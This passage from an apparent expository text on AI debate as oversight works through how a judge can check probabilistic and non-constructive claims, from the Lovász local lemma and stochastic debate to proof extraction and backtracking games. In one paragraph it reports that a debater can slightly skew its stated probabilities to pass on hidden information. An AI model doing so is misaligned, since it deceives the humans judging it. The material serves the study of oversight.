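If the opponent names nobody, how much the judge learns depends on who tossed the coins. A dishonest defender could toss them and then secretly make 30 people know each other. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a hidden group much smaller than the square root of the number of people, here about 181. But if the judge tosses the coins, nobody needs to search for a group. Once the defender has established the sum, the judge knows that the chance of this pattern being bad is about 2 in 10²⁸, although nobody has checked it.

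### When good outcomes are rare

A union bound cannot prove that a good outcome exists once the expected number of bad events exceeds 1, even if one does exist. Suppose an organiser gives each of several million people a red or blue badge, and each of 10 million ten-person committees must include both colours. Nobody sits on more than 19 committees. With random badges, a committee has a single colour with probability 1/512, so about 19,500 committees fail on average.

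The Lovász local lemma, from 1975, covers such cases. Its simplest form applies when each bad event has probability at most p and is independent of all but at most d of the others. If e × p × (d + 1) is at most 1, where e is about 2.718, there is a positive chance that no bad event happens. A committee here shares members with at most 10 × 18 = 180 others, and 2.718 × 1/512 × 181 is about 0.96, so suitable badges exist.

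This is convenient for a debate because the conditions are local and don't depend on the total number of committees. To dispute them, the opponent names a person on 20 committees or a committee with only nine members, and the judge can check by counting.

Sampling, however, won't find the badges. At least 55,000 of the committees share no members with one another, and the chance that random badges satisfy even those is less than 1 in 10⁴⁶. For all 10 million committees, the lemma guarantees only a chance of at least 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁶¹.

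Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, supplied a method that finds them.

1. Give everybody a random badge.
2. If some committee has a single colour, draw new badges for its ten members and leave everybody else's alone.
3. Repeat until every committee has both colours.

Redrawing can spoil a neighbouring committee, so it isn't obvious that the process ends. Moser and Tardos trace each redraw back to earlier ones that affected the same people, which gives a tree of causes. A particular tree with j redraws has probability at most (1/512)ʲ, and the lemma's condition limits how many trees there can be. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), the expected number of redraws is at most the number of events divided by d, which is about 56,000 in this example.

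For decades, the lemma often let a defender prove that an object existed without giving any efficient way to find it. Moser and Tardos recount that József Beck found the first efficient method in 1991, under much stricter conditions. For committees of 48 members, his method worked if each overlapped with no more than about two others, while the lemma allows roughly 100 trillion. Moser's *A constructive proof of the Lovász Local Lemma* (2008) came within a constant factor of the lemma's limit for a standard family of logic formulas, and the 2009 paper removed the remaining gap for almost all known applications.

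The method has to detect bad events efficiently, and it assumes that they depend on separate random choices, such as individual badges. *An Algorithmic Proof of the Lovász Local Lemma via Resampling Oracles* (Harvey and Vondrák, 2015) proved that a suitable way of redrawing exists wherever the original lemma applies, though it may not be efficient. It also gave efficient ways of redrawing for essentially all known applications. *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma* (Haeupler, 2010) showed that if the condition holds by a small margin, the number of redraws depends mainly on the number of random choices, which helps when there are too many bad events to list.

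### Probabilities that come from people

All the probabilities so far come from counting coin tosses. A defender might instead state the chance that a lawyer would approve a clause, and nobody can derive that number. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave a stochastic version of debate for such claims. The defender claims that a long procedure containing many of these judgements ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Each step then goes as follows.

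1. The defender states the probability p that the step comes out as 1, given the earlier results.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 through a copy that hasn't seen the other's number. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of them is honest.
3. The step's result is 1 if this number is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. The opponent can halt the debate if it thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts the question to people many times and compares the share of 1s with p. The defender loses if the two differ by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise wins.

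If the opponent never halts the debate, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The tolerance depends on a number K, which limits how much errors can grow. If every human probability shifts by at most some amount, the chance of a final "yes" must shift by less than K times that amount. For K = 1, the published constants give a tolerance of 1/600 and about 20 million samples for the one disputed step. The number of samples doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it grows with the square of K. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.)

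An honest defender of a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest defender of a false one at most 40%. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result reduces the chance of error to 1%. This works because the gap between the two percentages is fixed. If the honest side won only 50.0001% of its debates, the judge would need over a trillion repetitions. The procedure also needs a gap, so its chance of answering "yes" must be above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes and below 1/3 when it is no.

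Stochastic debate therefore can't confirm that a tiny probability is greater than zero. In the badge example, no practical number of samples could distinguish 1 in 10⁴⁶ from zero. Stochastic debate also works poorly for a union bound with many terms. Suppose a plan can fail in 1,000 ways, and the defender estimates the probability of each at 1 in 10,000, for a total of 0.1. If each estimate were too low by 1/600, the total would be about 1.8 and the argument would fail. Setting K to 1,000 makes the tolerance small enough, but the judge would then need about 20 trillion human answers to settle one dispute. A defender whose argument involves many rare events should derive their probabilities from coin tosses wherever it can.

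The tolerance also leaves the defender some freedom in the probabilities it states. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can alter these slightly and still win, and so pass on information unrelated to the question. Over many rounds, the amount of such information can become large.

### Averages that lead to an instance

When the debaters can calculate the averages, the defender can use the method of conditional expectations to turn the union bound into an instance without relying on luck. Suppose six people, A to F, need red or blue badges, and each of the committees ABC, ADE and BDF must have both colours. If the badges are assigned at random, each committee fails with probability 1/4, so the average number of failing committees is 3/4.

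The defender now fixes one badge at a time. For each person, it states the average number of failures if the badge is red and if it is blue. The judge checks that the mean of these two numbers equals the previous average. At least one of the two numbers is therefore no higher than the previous average, and the defender picks the colour with that number.

| Person | Average if red | Average if blue | Choice |
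|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 3/4 | red |
| B | 1 | 1/2 | blue |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | red |
| D | 1/2 | 1/2 | red |
| E | 1 | 0 | blue |
| F | 0 | 0 | red |

At the end, nothing is random, so the average is the number of failed committees, a whole number below 1 and therefore zero. The opponent can dispute any entry in the table. If it disputes the 1/2 for B, the defender lists the three committees' chances of failing as 0, 1/4 and 1/4, and the opponent picks one for the judge to check.

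This resembles the splitting debate for exact counts, except that the defender chooses which half to follow. Upper bounds can replace the exact averages, as long as at each step at least one of the two new bounds is no higher than the old one.

For 32 people and groups of ten, the defender fixes 496 pairs and computes sums of up to 64.5 million terms, which a computer can do. With 32,768 people and groups of 30, a direct sum has about 10¹⁰³ terms, so a bounded defender can draw a pattern at random but can't use the averages to find one. For the 10 million committees, the average number that fail starts at about 19,500, so the method guarantees only that no more than that will fail. Moser and Tardos also give a deterministic algorithm for such problems. It requires a fixed limit on the number of overlaps, a little slack in the lemma's condition and an efficient way to calculate the conditional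 probabilities.

### Hard functions and strings outside a range

Claude Shannon's 1949 counting argument shows that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates. The introduction's example, a function of 20 bits that no circuit of 30,000 gates can compute, is an instance of this argument.

*Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size* (Li, 2023) uses a formula in which a circuit with s gates and n inputs can be described in (s + 1)(7 + log₂(n + s)) bits. For 30,000 gates and 20 inputs, this is about 656,000 bits. A program that turns each description into the circuit's table of outputs therefore takes about 656,000 bits as input and returns 1,048,576 bits. Any table it never returns belongs to a function with no circuit of that size.

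The range avoidance problem is to find a string that a circuit never outputs, given that the circuit has more output bits than input bits. The pigeonhole principle guarantees that such a string exists. In other problems, the principle guarantees a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output, which a judge can check by running the circuit twice. Checking that a string is never output requires ruling out every input, as *Downward self-reducibility in the total function polynomial hierarchy* (2025) notes. An opponent can refute a proposed string by naming one input that produces it.

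Union-bound arguments translate into this problem, according to *Separations above TFNP from Sherali-Adams Lower Bounds* (2026). In the example of 32 people, a pattern normally takes 496 bits, but one that contains a uniform group of ten can be described in 478. This description uses 26 bits to identify the group, one bit to say whether its members are acquaintances or strangers, and 451 bits for the remaining pairs. A program that expands these descriptions misses every good pattern. The saving of 18 bits also recovers the earlier estimate, because 2⁻¹⁸ is about 3.8 in a million.

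For hard functions, the defender could use a version of the method of conditional expectations, filling in the table one entry at a time and always choosing the value that fewer of the remaining circuits give. Each entry rules out at least half of them, so after about 656,000 entries none are left, and the rest of the table can be anything. But this requires counting the remaining circuits at every step. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, recount that Aydınlıoğlu, Gutfreund and colleagues built a table in roughly this way in 2011 using approximate counts. Their table could depend on borderline cases, where an approximate count could give either answer.

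A method is single-valued if every successful run gives the same answer. This matters if the judge wants one table. Tossing coins almost always gives a hard function, but a different one each time, so two honest copies of a defender would give different answers about entry 7 in cross-examination.

### Two provers and one string

Chen, Hirahara and Ren (2023) found a single-valued method that works for infinitely many input lengths and needs one bit of advice to identify them. Li simplified the method and made it work for every length. The method uses two competing provers and a polynomial-time judge.

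Suppose a circuit C turns n bits into 2n bits. (Oliver Korten showed how to reduce the case of a single extra bit to this one.) An honest prover follows a fixed procedure.

1. Write all the 2n-bit strings in order along the bottom of a binary tree, with n bits on each leaf, so that each pair of neighbouring leaves spells out one string.
2. Work upwards, finishing the left branch before the right one and both before the node above them. Give each node the smallest n-bit string that C turns into the strings on its two children.
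3. Stop at the first node for which there is no such string. The strings on its two children, put together, lie outside C's range.

The procedure has to stop, because C has at most 2ⁿ different outputs and there are 2²ⁿ strings along the bottom. For example, let n be 1, and let C turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 01. The bottom reads 00, 01, 10, 11. The node above 00 gets 0, and the node above 01 gets 1. The node above those two has the children 0 and 1, which form 01, so it gets 1. The next pair along the bottom is 10, which C never outputs, so 10 is the answer.

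The full record can be enormous, but anyone can rebuild a finished branch from its top string by running C downwards, so a prover sends only the top strings of the finished branches and the two strings where it stopped. For n = 100, this takes at most 20,200 bits, although the tree has more than 10⁶⁰ leaves.

Each prover sends its record without seeing the other's. If the records differ, the judge finds a node where they give different strings. If C maps both strings to the same output, the smaller string is right. Otherwise, the records must also differ at one of the node's children, so the judge moves down to that child and repeats the test. If the judge reaches a leaf, it knows the correct value there. With n = 100, the judge moves down at most 201 times.

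In the small example, a dishonest prover might claim that 11 is the answer and that the node above 10 has the string 0. C turns 0 into 00, but the left leaf is 1, so the judge rejects that record.

Questions that a polynomial-time judge can decide in this way form the class S₂P. The prover arguing for the correct answer has one message that wins against every message from the other prover. Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced the idea, according to *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026). In Li's version for strings, the judge obtains the same correct string whenever at least one prover is honest.

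Applying this to the program that turns circuit descriptions into tables singles out one hard function for every large enough n. The table has 2ⁿ entries, so the judge's time is polynomial in the length of the table but exponential in n. It follows that some function in the corresponding complexity class, S₂E, needs circuits with about 2ⁿ/n gates.

The provers need much more power than the judge. At every node, they have to find the smallest input that gives a certain output, or know that there is none. For n = 100, this can mean trying about 10³⁰ inputs at a single node. A program could compute the agreed string in polynomial time if it had coin tosses and an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. Real models have no such device, so bounded debaters generally can't do what the honest prover must do.

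### Later improvements

Korten and Pitassi (2024), in *Strong vs. Weak Range Avoidance and the Linear Ordering Principle*, simplified the judge's task by translating range avoidance into the problem of finding the smallest item in an ordered list too long to write out. Each prover names an item, and the judge compares the two and keeps the smaller. If the supposed ordering is faulty, a few items that show the fault also count as a solution. Edward Hirsch and Ilya Volkovich have since shown how to find the smallest item by repeatedly estimating the average rank of a subset.

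These methods work only if the circuit has noticeably more possible outputs than inputs. Korten and Pitassi proved that the methods fail when there is only one more possible output than there are inputs, at least for algorithms that can learn about the circuit only by asking for its outputs.

In July 2026, Ren and Williams replaced the competing provers with a series of questions. For each question, a single prover sends a proof, which a judge checks using coin tosses. This method also leads to a function that needs circuits of about 2ⁿ/n gates. But the guarantee holds only for infinitely many input lengths, while Li's holds for all of them, and the method again needs one bit of advice.

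According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), a deterministic polynomial-time method for range avoidance, even one that needed an NP oracle, would produce hard functions, Ramsey graphs, optimal error-correcting codes and other objects that are so far easier to obtain at random than to construct deliberately. Until somebody finds a method that also runs without the oracle, a bounded defender who needs a table for a hard function can let the judge generate one by tossing coins and rely on Shannon's count.

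## Proofs by contradiction and what can be extracted from them

Unlike a proof that most objects have the property, a proof by contradiction doesn't give the defender a way to find an instance by random choice. The defender supposes that no x has property P, derives something impossible, and concludes that some x has P. Strictly, the derivation shows only that the x's can't all lack P. Getting from there to the conclusion requires double-negation elimination, which mathematicians have argued about for more than a century.

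### Two readings of "there is"

A classical mathematician can safely go from "not every x lacks P" to "there is an x with P", because in classical mathematics the two mean the same thing. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held instead that an object exists only if someone can construct it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic*, he observed in 1908 that people had taken the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") from reasoning about finite situations and extended it to infinite collections without justification.

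In 1932, Andrei Kolmogorov proposed reading each statement as a problem to solve. *Intuitionism and Intuitionistic Logic* recounts that Arend Heyting, Brouwer's student, published a precise account in 1934 of what a proof has to contain. The two readings compare as follows.

| Statement | Classical reading | What a constructive proof must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A and B are not both false | A proof of A or a proof of B |
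| There is an x with P | Not every x lacks P | A particular x and a proof that it has P |
| If A, then B | A is not true while B is false | A method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| Not A | A is false | A derivation of a contradiction from A |

Constructive logic allows many proofs by contradiction. The usual proof that √2 is not a fraction supposes that it is one and derives a contradiction, which is what the last row requires. Only the reverse direction is disputed, where someone supposes "not A", derives a contradiction and concludes A.

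So a defender can sometimes avoid the dispute by claiming less. To show that a model does not answer every question correctly, the defender can assume that it does and derive a contradiction. The defender needs double-negation elimination only if they go on to claim that there is a question the model gets wrong.

### A line that the judge can check

Double-negation elimination takes one line in a derivation. Suppose line 40 reads "it is not the case that no input crashes the program". Line 41 then reads "some input crashes the program, by double-negation elimination from line 40". The judge only has to see that line 40 is line 41 with two negations in front. Irving and colleagues note that a human can check a simple enough inference even when it involves concepts the human doesn't know, and this step is simple enough.

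The opponent can still argue that the defender's conclusion doesn't match the supposition it refuted. If the defender derived its contradiction by supposing that no input crashes the program or makes it hang, then it has shown only that some input does one or the other. The defender loses if it concludes in line 41 that some input crashes the program.

An opponent might also object to proof by contradiction itself, so the rules of the debate must settle beforehand whether the judge accepts it. Accepting it as a general rule amounts to accepting excluded middle, since adding either to constructive logic gives classical logic. In 1933, Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found an answer to whether accepting it is risky.

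### Translating a classical proof

Gödel and Gentzen worked independently, and apparently neither knew that Kolmogorov had already published a similar method. *Unifying Conservation as Translation for General Calculi* (2026) reports that Gentzen withdrew his paper at the proof stage when he learned of Gödel's result.

Their method rewrites every statement in a classical proof. "There is an x with P" becomes "not every x lacks P", and "A or B" becomes "A and B are not both false". "And", "if" and "for all" stay as they are. The method also puts two negations in front of each basic statement, though this is unnecessary in arithmetic because constructive logic can already settle whether two given numbers are equal. If the original proof is valid, the rewritten statements have a constructive proof.

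For example, suppose a help desk logs the number of open tickets at the end of each day, and the log never ends. Call a day stalled if the next day has at least as many open tickets. Day 0 has five open tickets. The defender claims that some day is stalled and argues as follows.

1. Some day m has the lowest count in the whole log.
2. Day m + 1 therefore has at least as many open tickets as day m.
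3. So day m is stalled.

A constructive judge rejects line 1 because nobody can work out m by reading the log. Even after a thousand days with one open ticket each, the next day might have none.

The translation turns line 1 into "it is impossible that no day has the lowest count", which has a constructive proof. Suppose no day has the lowest count. Then no day has a count of 0, because that would be the lowest. With 0 ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 1, then 2, 3, 4 and 5. But day 0 has a count of 5, which is a contradiction.

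Line 3 becomes "it is impossible that no day is stalled". If no day were stalled, the count would fall every day, and no day could have the lowest count. The new proof uses only constructive steps, but it still doesn't identify a stalled day. *Computational Interpretations of Markov's principle* (2016) also notes that, for existence claims in general, it isn't clear how to extract a witness after this translation.

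The translation would turn any contradiction in classical arithmetic into a contradiction in constructive arithmetic. A judge who already trusts constructive arithmetic therefore takes on no extra risk of inconsistency by accepting double-negation elimination.

### Friedman's substitution

In 1978, Harvey Friedman found a simple way to get from the doubly negated claim to the plain one. He presented it in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions* as an elementary argument about the form of proofs. Earlier methods were much more complicated. *Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) gives the details.

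Constructive logic treats "not B" as short for "B implies a contradiction". Constructive proofs mostly use "contradiction" as a placeholder, so they remain valid if another statement replaces it. Friedman replaced it with the claim the defender wants to prove, and replaced every other basic statement B with "B or the claim".

Let G be "there is a stalled day". The translated proof established "not not G", which means "if G implies a contradiction, then there is a contradiction". Substituting G for the contradiction turns this into "if G implies G, then G". Since G implies G, the defender has proved G.

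The substitution also turns the proof about tickets into instructions. "No day has a count of 0" was short for "a day with a count of 0 leads to a contradiction". It becomes "a day with a count of 0 leads to a stalled day", and the argument runs like this.

1. If a day has a count of 0, it is stalled, because the next count can't be lower.
2. If a day has a count of 1, look at the next day. Either that day's count is at least 1, so the first day is stalled, or its count is 0, so that day is itself stalled by line 1.
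3. The same reasoning covers counts of 2, 3, 4 and 5.
4. Day 0 has a count of 5, so there is a stalled day among days 0 to 5.

If the log begins 5, 3, 4, the method stops at day 1, since the count then rises from 3 to 4. The defender can give "day 1" as an ordinary witness, and the judge can check it by comparing two numbers. Day 1 needn't have the lowest count in the log. The original proof used the day that does, which may come years later or be impossible to identify.

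Friedman's method works when the property is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a given object has it. Classical and constructive arithmetic prove exactly the same existence claims about such properties, including those of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". A judge who prefers constructive proofs therefore has no reason to reject a classical arithmetic proof of such a claim, because the defender could always supply a constructive one, though it may be much longer.

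*When Agda met Vampire* (2026) uses a similar trick to connect two programs. Vampire searches for proofs automatically by negating the goal and deriving a contradiction, while Agda checks constructive proofs. If every premise has the form "if these facts hold, so does that one", replacing the contradiction with the goal gives a proof that Agda can accept.

Different extraction methods can produce different witnesses from the same classical proof. *The Computational Content of Classical Arithmetic* (Avigad, 2009) gives an example that fits the ticket log. Suppose days 1 and 4 are both stalled. A defender could argue that if some unrelated statement is true, day 1 proves the claim, and if it is false, day 4 does. The proof is classically correct but gives no reason to favour either day. Two honest copies of the defender might extract different days, just as they might name different winning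 openings in Chomp.

### Herbrand's list of candidates

For some classical proofs, Herbrand's theorem guarantees a finite list of candidates, at least one of which must be a witness. The premises must be general rules with no "there is" inside them, and the property must contain neither "there is" nor "for all". *Approximate Counting and the Provability of Combinatorial Principles* (2026) states the theorem in a form that suits a debate. If the premises prove that some x has P, then finitely many particular cases of the premises are enough to imply "t₁ has P, or …, or tᵣ has P" for some finite list of explicit expressions t₁, …, tᵣ. The judge can then test the candidates one at a time.

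Suppose a program has versions 0 to 1,024, where version 0 passes a test and version 1,024 fails it. The defender claims that some version passes while the next one fails. If there were no such version, passing would carry over from each version to the next, and version 1,024 would pass too. The candidates for this version are 0 to 1,023, and none can be left out, because the only change from passing to failing could come right after any of them.

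The proof can be much shorter than the list. If passing carries over from each version to the next, it also carries over two versions at a time, then four, then eight, and ten doublings reach 1,024. Forty doublings cover about 1.1 trillion versions, each of which has its own entry in the list.

More elaborate lemmas widen the gap. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* recounts results by Statman and Orevkov showing that removing lemmas from a proof can lengthen it by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. *Proof Theory* (2017) notes that such growth is sometimes unavoidable. For scale, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 is 65,536, and adding one more 2 to the stack gives a number with 19,729 digits.

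A long list of candidates can sometimes be searched quickly. With 1,024 candidates, the defender tests version 512, keeps the half that begins with a pass and ends with a failure, and repeats this until a suitable pair is found, after ten tests. This works only if the candidates are in order and each test gives a definite answer. The proof about powers of √2 leaves only two candidates, but there is no quick test to tell which one is right.

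### Searches with no time limit

A judge might know that a search can't fail but have no proof from which anyone can extract a bound on the search. Suppose the judge has accepted, on grounds outside arithmetic, that a certain program can't run forever. By Markov's principle, the program must then stop at some particular step. More generally, if a program can test each object for a property P, and the objects can't all fail the test, then some object has P.

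The search tests object 0, then object 1, and so on until one succeeds. But the principle gives no limit on how long this takes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Constructive Mathematics* says the search might outlast the universe. Brouwer rejected the principle, and most constructive mathematicians are suspicious of it.

Markov's rule is less controversial. If constructive arithmetic proves, without further assumptions, that P is decidable and that not every object lacks P, then it also proves that some object has P. Friedman's method gives this second proof, and one can extract from it a program that finds such an object.

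In a debate, the difference affects what the defender should claim. If the defender claims only that the program eventually stops, an opponent can't refute this by running the program for a billion steps. The judge can check a claim that the program stops within a million steps, but the defender needs a proof of that limit, which Markov's principle doesn't provide.

### Where extraction stops helping

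An extracted limit may be useless in practice. Selinger's example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, whose best-known proof begins by supposing that there are not. Suppose no prime is larger than 1,000. The product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, plus 1, is not divisible by any number from 2 to 1,000, so its prime factors are all larger than 1,000, which is a contradiction. The proof therefore limits the search for a prime above 1,000 to numbers no larger than that result, which has 2,568 digits, although the first such prime is 1,009.

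Collisions in SHA-256 are harder to extract. The pigeonhole argument gives a finite list of candidates, all the pairs of 257-bit messages, but there are about 2⁵¹³ pairs, too many to search.

The theorem that a collision exists is constructively valid. On a finite domain, one can in principle test every object for a decidable property, so either some object has it or none does. Constructive arithmetic proves this, so double-negation elimination for such claims is a theorem rather than an extra assumption. The two readings of "there is" then differ only in how much computation the search takes, which for SHA-256 is far more than a bounded defender can do.

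On infinite domains, extraction can fail when the property contains a further "for all". One example is the claim that some day has the lowest count in the ticket log, meaning that there is a day m such that for every day k, the count on day m is no higher than on day k. This claim is classically true of every log. But suppose a program is meant to find such a day by reading the log. If the log has one open ticket every day, the program must still answer at some point, perhaps after reading 1,000 entries. Another log could contain the same 1,000 entries followed by a day with no open tickets, and the program would give the same answer for that log, where it is wrong.

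Friedman's substitution fails in this example because it produces only "for every k, either the count on day m is no higher than on day k, or the claim is true". To finish the proof, the defender would need to know whether the count on day m is no higher than on any day k or the claim is true for some other reason, and finding that out from the separate statements would require checking every k. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains that the simple version of Herbrand's theorem doesn't cover such claims either. The defender can still submit the classical derivation, or try to win under rules that let it change its candidate when the opponent finds a day with a lower count.

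### When the judge may answer "I don't know"

Everything so far assumes that each case has a yes-or-no answer, but many questions that matter in AI debate don't obviously have one. Suppose two safety filters examine the same draft answer about chemistry, and one labels it harmful while the other labels it harmless. The defender argues that the draft is either harmful or not harmful, so one of the filters is wrong. This is a non-constructive proof with two candidates, much like the one about powers of √2.

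If the judge can answer "I don't know", it may be unable to confirm either that the draft is harmful or that it is not, and the opponent can use this to challenge the defender's argument. Whether the argument holds depends on what "harmful" means. If it means that following the instructions produces more than a gram of a listed toxin, the draft either is harmful or isn't, so one filter is wrong even if nobody knows which. If it means that the judge would call the draft harmful after careful thought, a borderline draft might fit neither label, and the argument doesn't show that either filter made a mistake.

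Proofs by contradiction can fail for the same reason. Suppose drafts are numbered 0 to 1,000, each with one more detail than the last, and the judge calls draft 0 "not harmful" and draft 1,000 "harmful". The argument about software versions doesn't prove that some draft the judge calls "not harmful" comes immediately before one the judge calls "harmful", because the judge can also answer "I don't know". If the judge says "not harmful" up to draft 400, "I don't know" from 401 to 600, and "harmful" from 601 onwards, no such pair exists.

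The derivation goes wrong at draft 401. The defender supposes that the judge doesn't call it harmful, and concludes that the judge must call it "not harmful". An opponent who points to that step wins as soon as the judge is asked about the draft.

The defender can repair the claim by describing the answers instead of the drafts. Every draft gets either "not harmful" or some other answer, so there must be a draft that gets "not harmful" immediately before one that doesn't. Ten questions are enough to find such a pair, which here is drafts 400 and 401. The repaired claim is weaker, since it doesn't say that draft 401 is harmful, but the judge can check it.

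The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Saul Kripke's models, in which knowledge grows in stages. Suppose a laboratory will report tomorrow which of two barrels leaks. Today, the judge knows that the barrels can't both be sound, but hasn't established that either particular barrel leaks. Under the constructive reading, "not every barrel is sound" holds today, but "there is a leaking barrel" doesn't hold until the report arrives. The classical reading is better for a judge who only wants to know whether to evacuate the building.

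Replacing yes-or-no answers with probabilities doesn't restore excluded middle by itself. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the defender gives a probability of 3/4 that a human would say a medical study has a clear methodological flaw. Neither "the study is flawed" nor "the study is not flawed" follows from that number. The debaters could agree to call a study flawed if more than half of people would say so. Every study is then either flawed or not flawed, but if the true share is extremely close to half, the debaters can't tell which by asking any practical number of people. A computer deciding whether a real number is exactly zero has a similar problem, because it may round a tiny positive number down to zero.

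A judge who always gives an answer may also be confidently wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of using debate for safety, and suggests letting debaters block types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. Blocking a claim leaves open whether there is a fact of the matter. If there is, the defender can still argue by cases without asking the judge which case holds, as with the two filters and the gram of toxin. If there isn't, the rules must also block "either harmful or not harmful", or the defender could use it to reach a conclusion that no answer from the judge would support.

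## Letting the defender change its candidate

In the endless help-desk log, some day has the lowest number of open tickets, but no program can always find it. Under the witness rule, the defender has to name a day anyway, and loses if the opponent finds one with a lower count. If the rules instead let the defender switch to the day the opponent just named, each objection gives the defender a day with fewer open tickets, and the count can't keep falling forever.

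Games of this kind give a third way to reduce a proof by contradiction to elementary checks. The other two are to accept double-negation elimination as a rule and to extract a witness from the proof.

### Answering the same challenge twice

Paul Lorenzen proposed in 1958 that the meaning of logical words lies in how people attack and defend claims that contain them. Under the rules in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, a player who claims that there is an x with property P must name one when challenged. An opponent can attack the claim "not A" by asserting A, and the player who made the claim has no direct defence.

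Suppose the defender claims that if not every input is safe, then some input crashes the program. Here "safe" means "does not crash". The dialogue might begin like this.

1. The opponent grants that not every input is safe, and challenges the defender to show that some input crashes the program.
2. The defender attacks what the opponent has granted by asserting that every input is safe.
3. The opponent asks about input 7.
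4. The defender says that input 7 is safe.
5. The opponent says that input 7 crashes the program.

Under the rules for constructive logic, the defender may answer only the latest open challenge, so it can't go back to step 1. It can only repeat its attack from step 2, and the dialogue never ends. The rules for classical logic let the defender answer any earlier challenge, and more than once. The defender therefore returns to step 1 and names input 7, which the opponent has just said crashes the program.

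In this dialogue, the defender may assert a basic statement such as "input 7 crashes the program" only after the opponent has asserted it, and nobody runs the program to check. A win therefore shows that the conclusion follows from what the opponent granted. A judge who wants to know about the program itself needs a game in which somebody checks the basic statements.

### Coquand's game

*A semantics of evidence for classical arithmetic* (Coquand, 1993) describes a game in which the debaters choose values as in ordinary debate, but the defender may withdraw a choice and make another, and may later return to a position it has left. The opponent has to answer the defender's latest move. Coquand calls this "rather unfair" to the opponent.

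The defender still can't win every claim, because it has to win after finitely many moves. If the number of tickets rises by one every day, the claim that some day has the highest count is false. The defender names day 5, the opponent names day 6, the defender switches to day 6, the opponent names day 7, and this continues forever, so the defender never wins. According to *A 4-hours Course in Recursive Game Theory for Classical Arithmetic* (Berardi, 2014), games in which players can retract each move finitely many times give a sound and complete model of truth for classical arithmetic.

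The drinker paradox shows how a change of candidate can settle a debate. The claim is that every pub with at least one customer contains someone such that, if that person is drinking, everybody is. This is easy to prove in classical logic. If everybody is drinking, any customer will do. If somebody isn't drinking, that person will do, because the "if" part is false. A debate about the claim could go as follows (Alice and Bob are customers here, not debaters).

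1. The defender names Alice.
2. The opponent objects that Alice is drinking and Bob isn't. The judge looks at both of them, and the objection is correct.
3. The defender switches to Bob.
4. To refute Bob as a candidate, the opponent would need him to be drinking, but the judge has just seen that he isn't. The defender wins.

The defender never has to search the pub, and Bob turns out to be a genuine witness. But if the opponent had pointed to Carol, who is drinking, the defender would have won with Alice. The judge would then not know whether Alice is a witness, because somebody at another table might not be drinking. Coquand's talk *A Semantics of Evidence for Classical Arithmetic* (2009) notes that the defender has no computable winning strategy for this claim, or for the claim about a lowest value, unless it can change its mind. (This applies to endless collections, since anyone could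 in principle check a finite pub.)

Now suppose the help desk has three open tickets on day 0, and the defender claims that some day has the lowest count.

| Candidate | Its count | Day the opponent names | Its count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 3 | Day 12 | 2 | The defender switches to day 12 |
| Day 12 | 2 | Day 90 | 1 | The defender switches to day 90 |
| Day 90 | 1 | Day 91 | 4 | The defender wins |

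The judge compares two numbers in each row. Each new candidate has a lower count than the last and no count is below zero, so the defender names at most four days, whatever the opponent does. But the defender can win without having found the minimum, as Coquand (2026) points out in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*. Here, day 400 might have no open tickets.

The judge can still be certain that some day has the lowest count. The counts can't keep falling, so the defender would win against any opponent. Without this argument, one win would show only that this opponent failed to refute day 90.

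### What a wrong candidate is good for

A candidate that isn't a witness may still be good enough for the next step of a proof. This can happen in the earlier proof that some day is stalled, meaning the next day has at least as many open tickets. Coquand shows how two strategies can carry out such an argument together. Here, the first proposes a day as the lowest, and the second tests the day after it.

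Suppose the counts begin 10, 8, 3, 27. The first strategy proposes day 0, and the second objects that day 1 has only 8. The first switches to day 1, and the second objects that day 2 has only 3. The first switches to day 2. Day 3 has 27, so the second strategy announces that day 2 is stalled, whether or not some later day has a lower count.

In other cases, the defender can win without giving the judge anything useful. Consider the claim that either the daily ticket count never exceeds some number, or for every number there is a day when the count exceeds it. The defender starts with the second half and asks the opponent for a number, and the opponent picks 40. The defender then switches to the first half and claims that the count never exceeds 40. If the opponent replies that day 212 has 47 tickets, the defender returns to the second half and answers 40 with day 212. The debate is short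 whatever the log contains, and the judge still doesn't know which half is true.

In this debate, the defender goes back to a position it had abandoned. Coquand calls backtracking "simple" if the defender never does this. The strategy for the lowest count is simple, but the claim that an infinite sequence of passes and failures contains infinitely many passes or infinitely many failures needs more complex backtracking. In *Games with 1-backtracking*, Berardi, Coquand and Hayashi (2010) found that games with a restricted form of backtracking cover many common non-constructive proofs, but not all.

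### An opponent whose replies follow a rule

Georg Kreisel's no-counterexample interpretation describes what such a defender can achieve. *On the No-Counterexample Interpretation* (Kohlenbach, 1997) dates it to papers of 1951 and 1952. Suppose the opponent's objections follow a fixed rule F, so that whenever the defender names day x, the opponent names day F(x). A rule that refuted every candidate would be a counterexample to the claim. Kreisel's version of the claim is that no such rule exists, which means that for every F there is a day x whose count is no higher than the count on day F(x).

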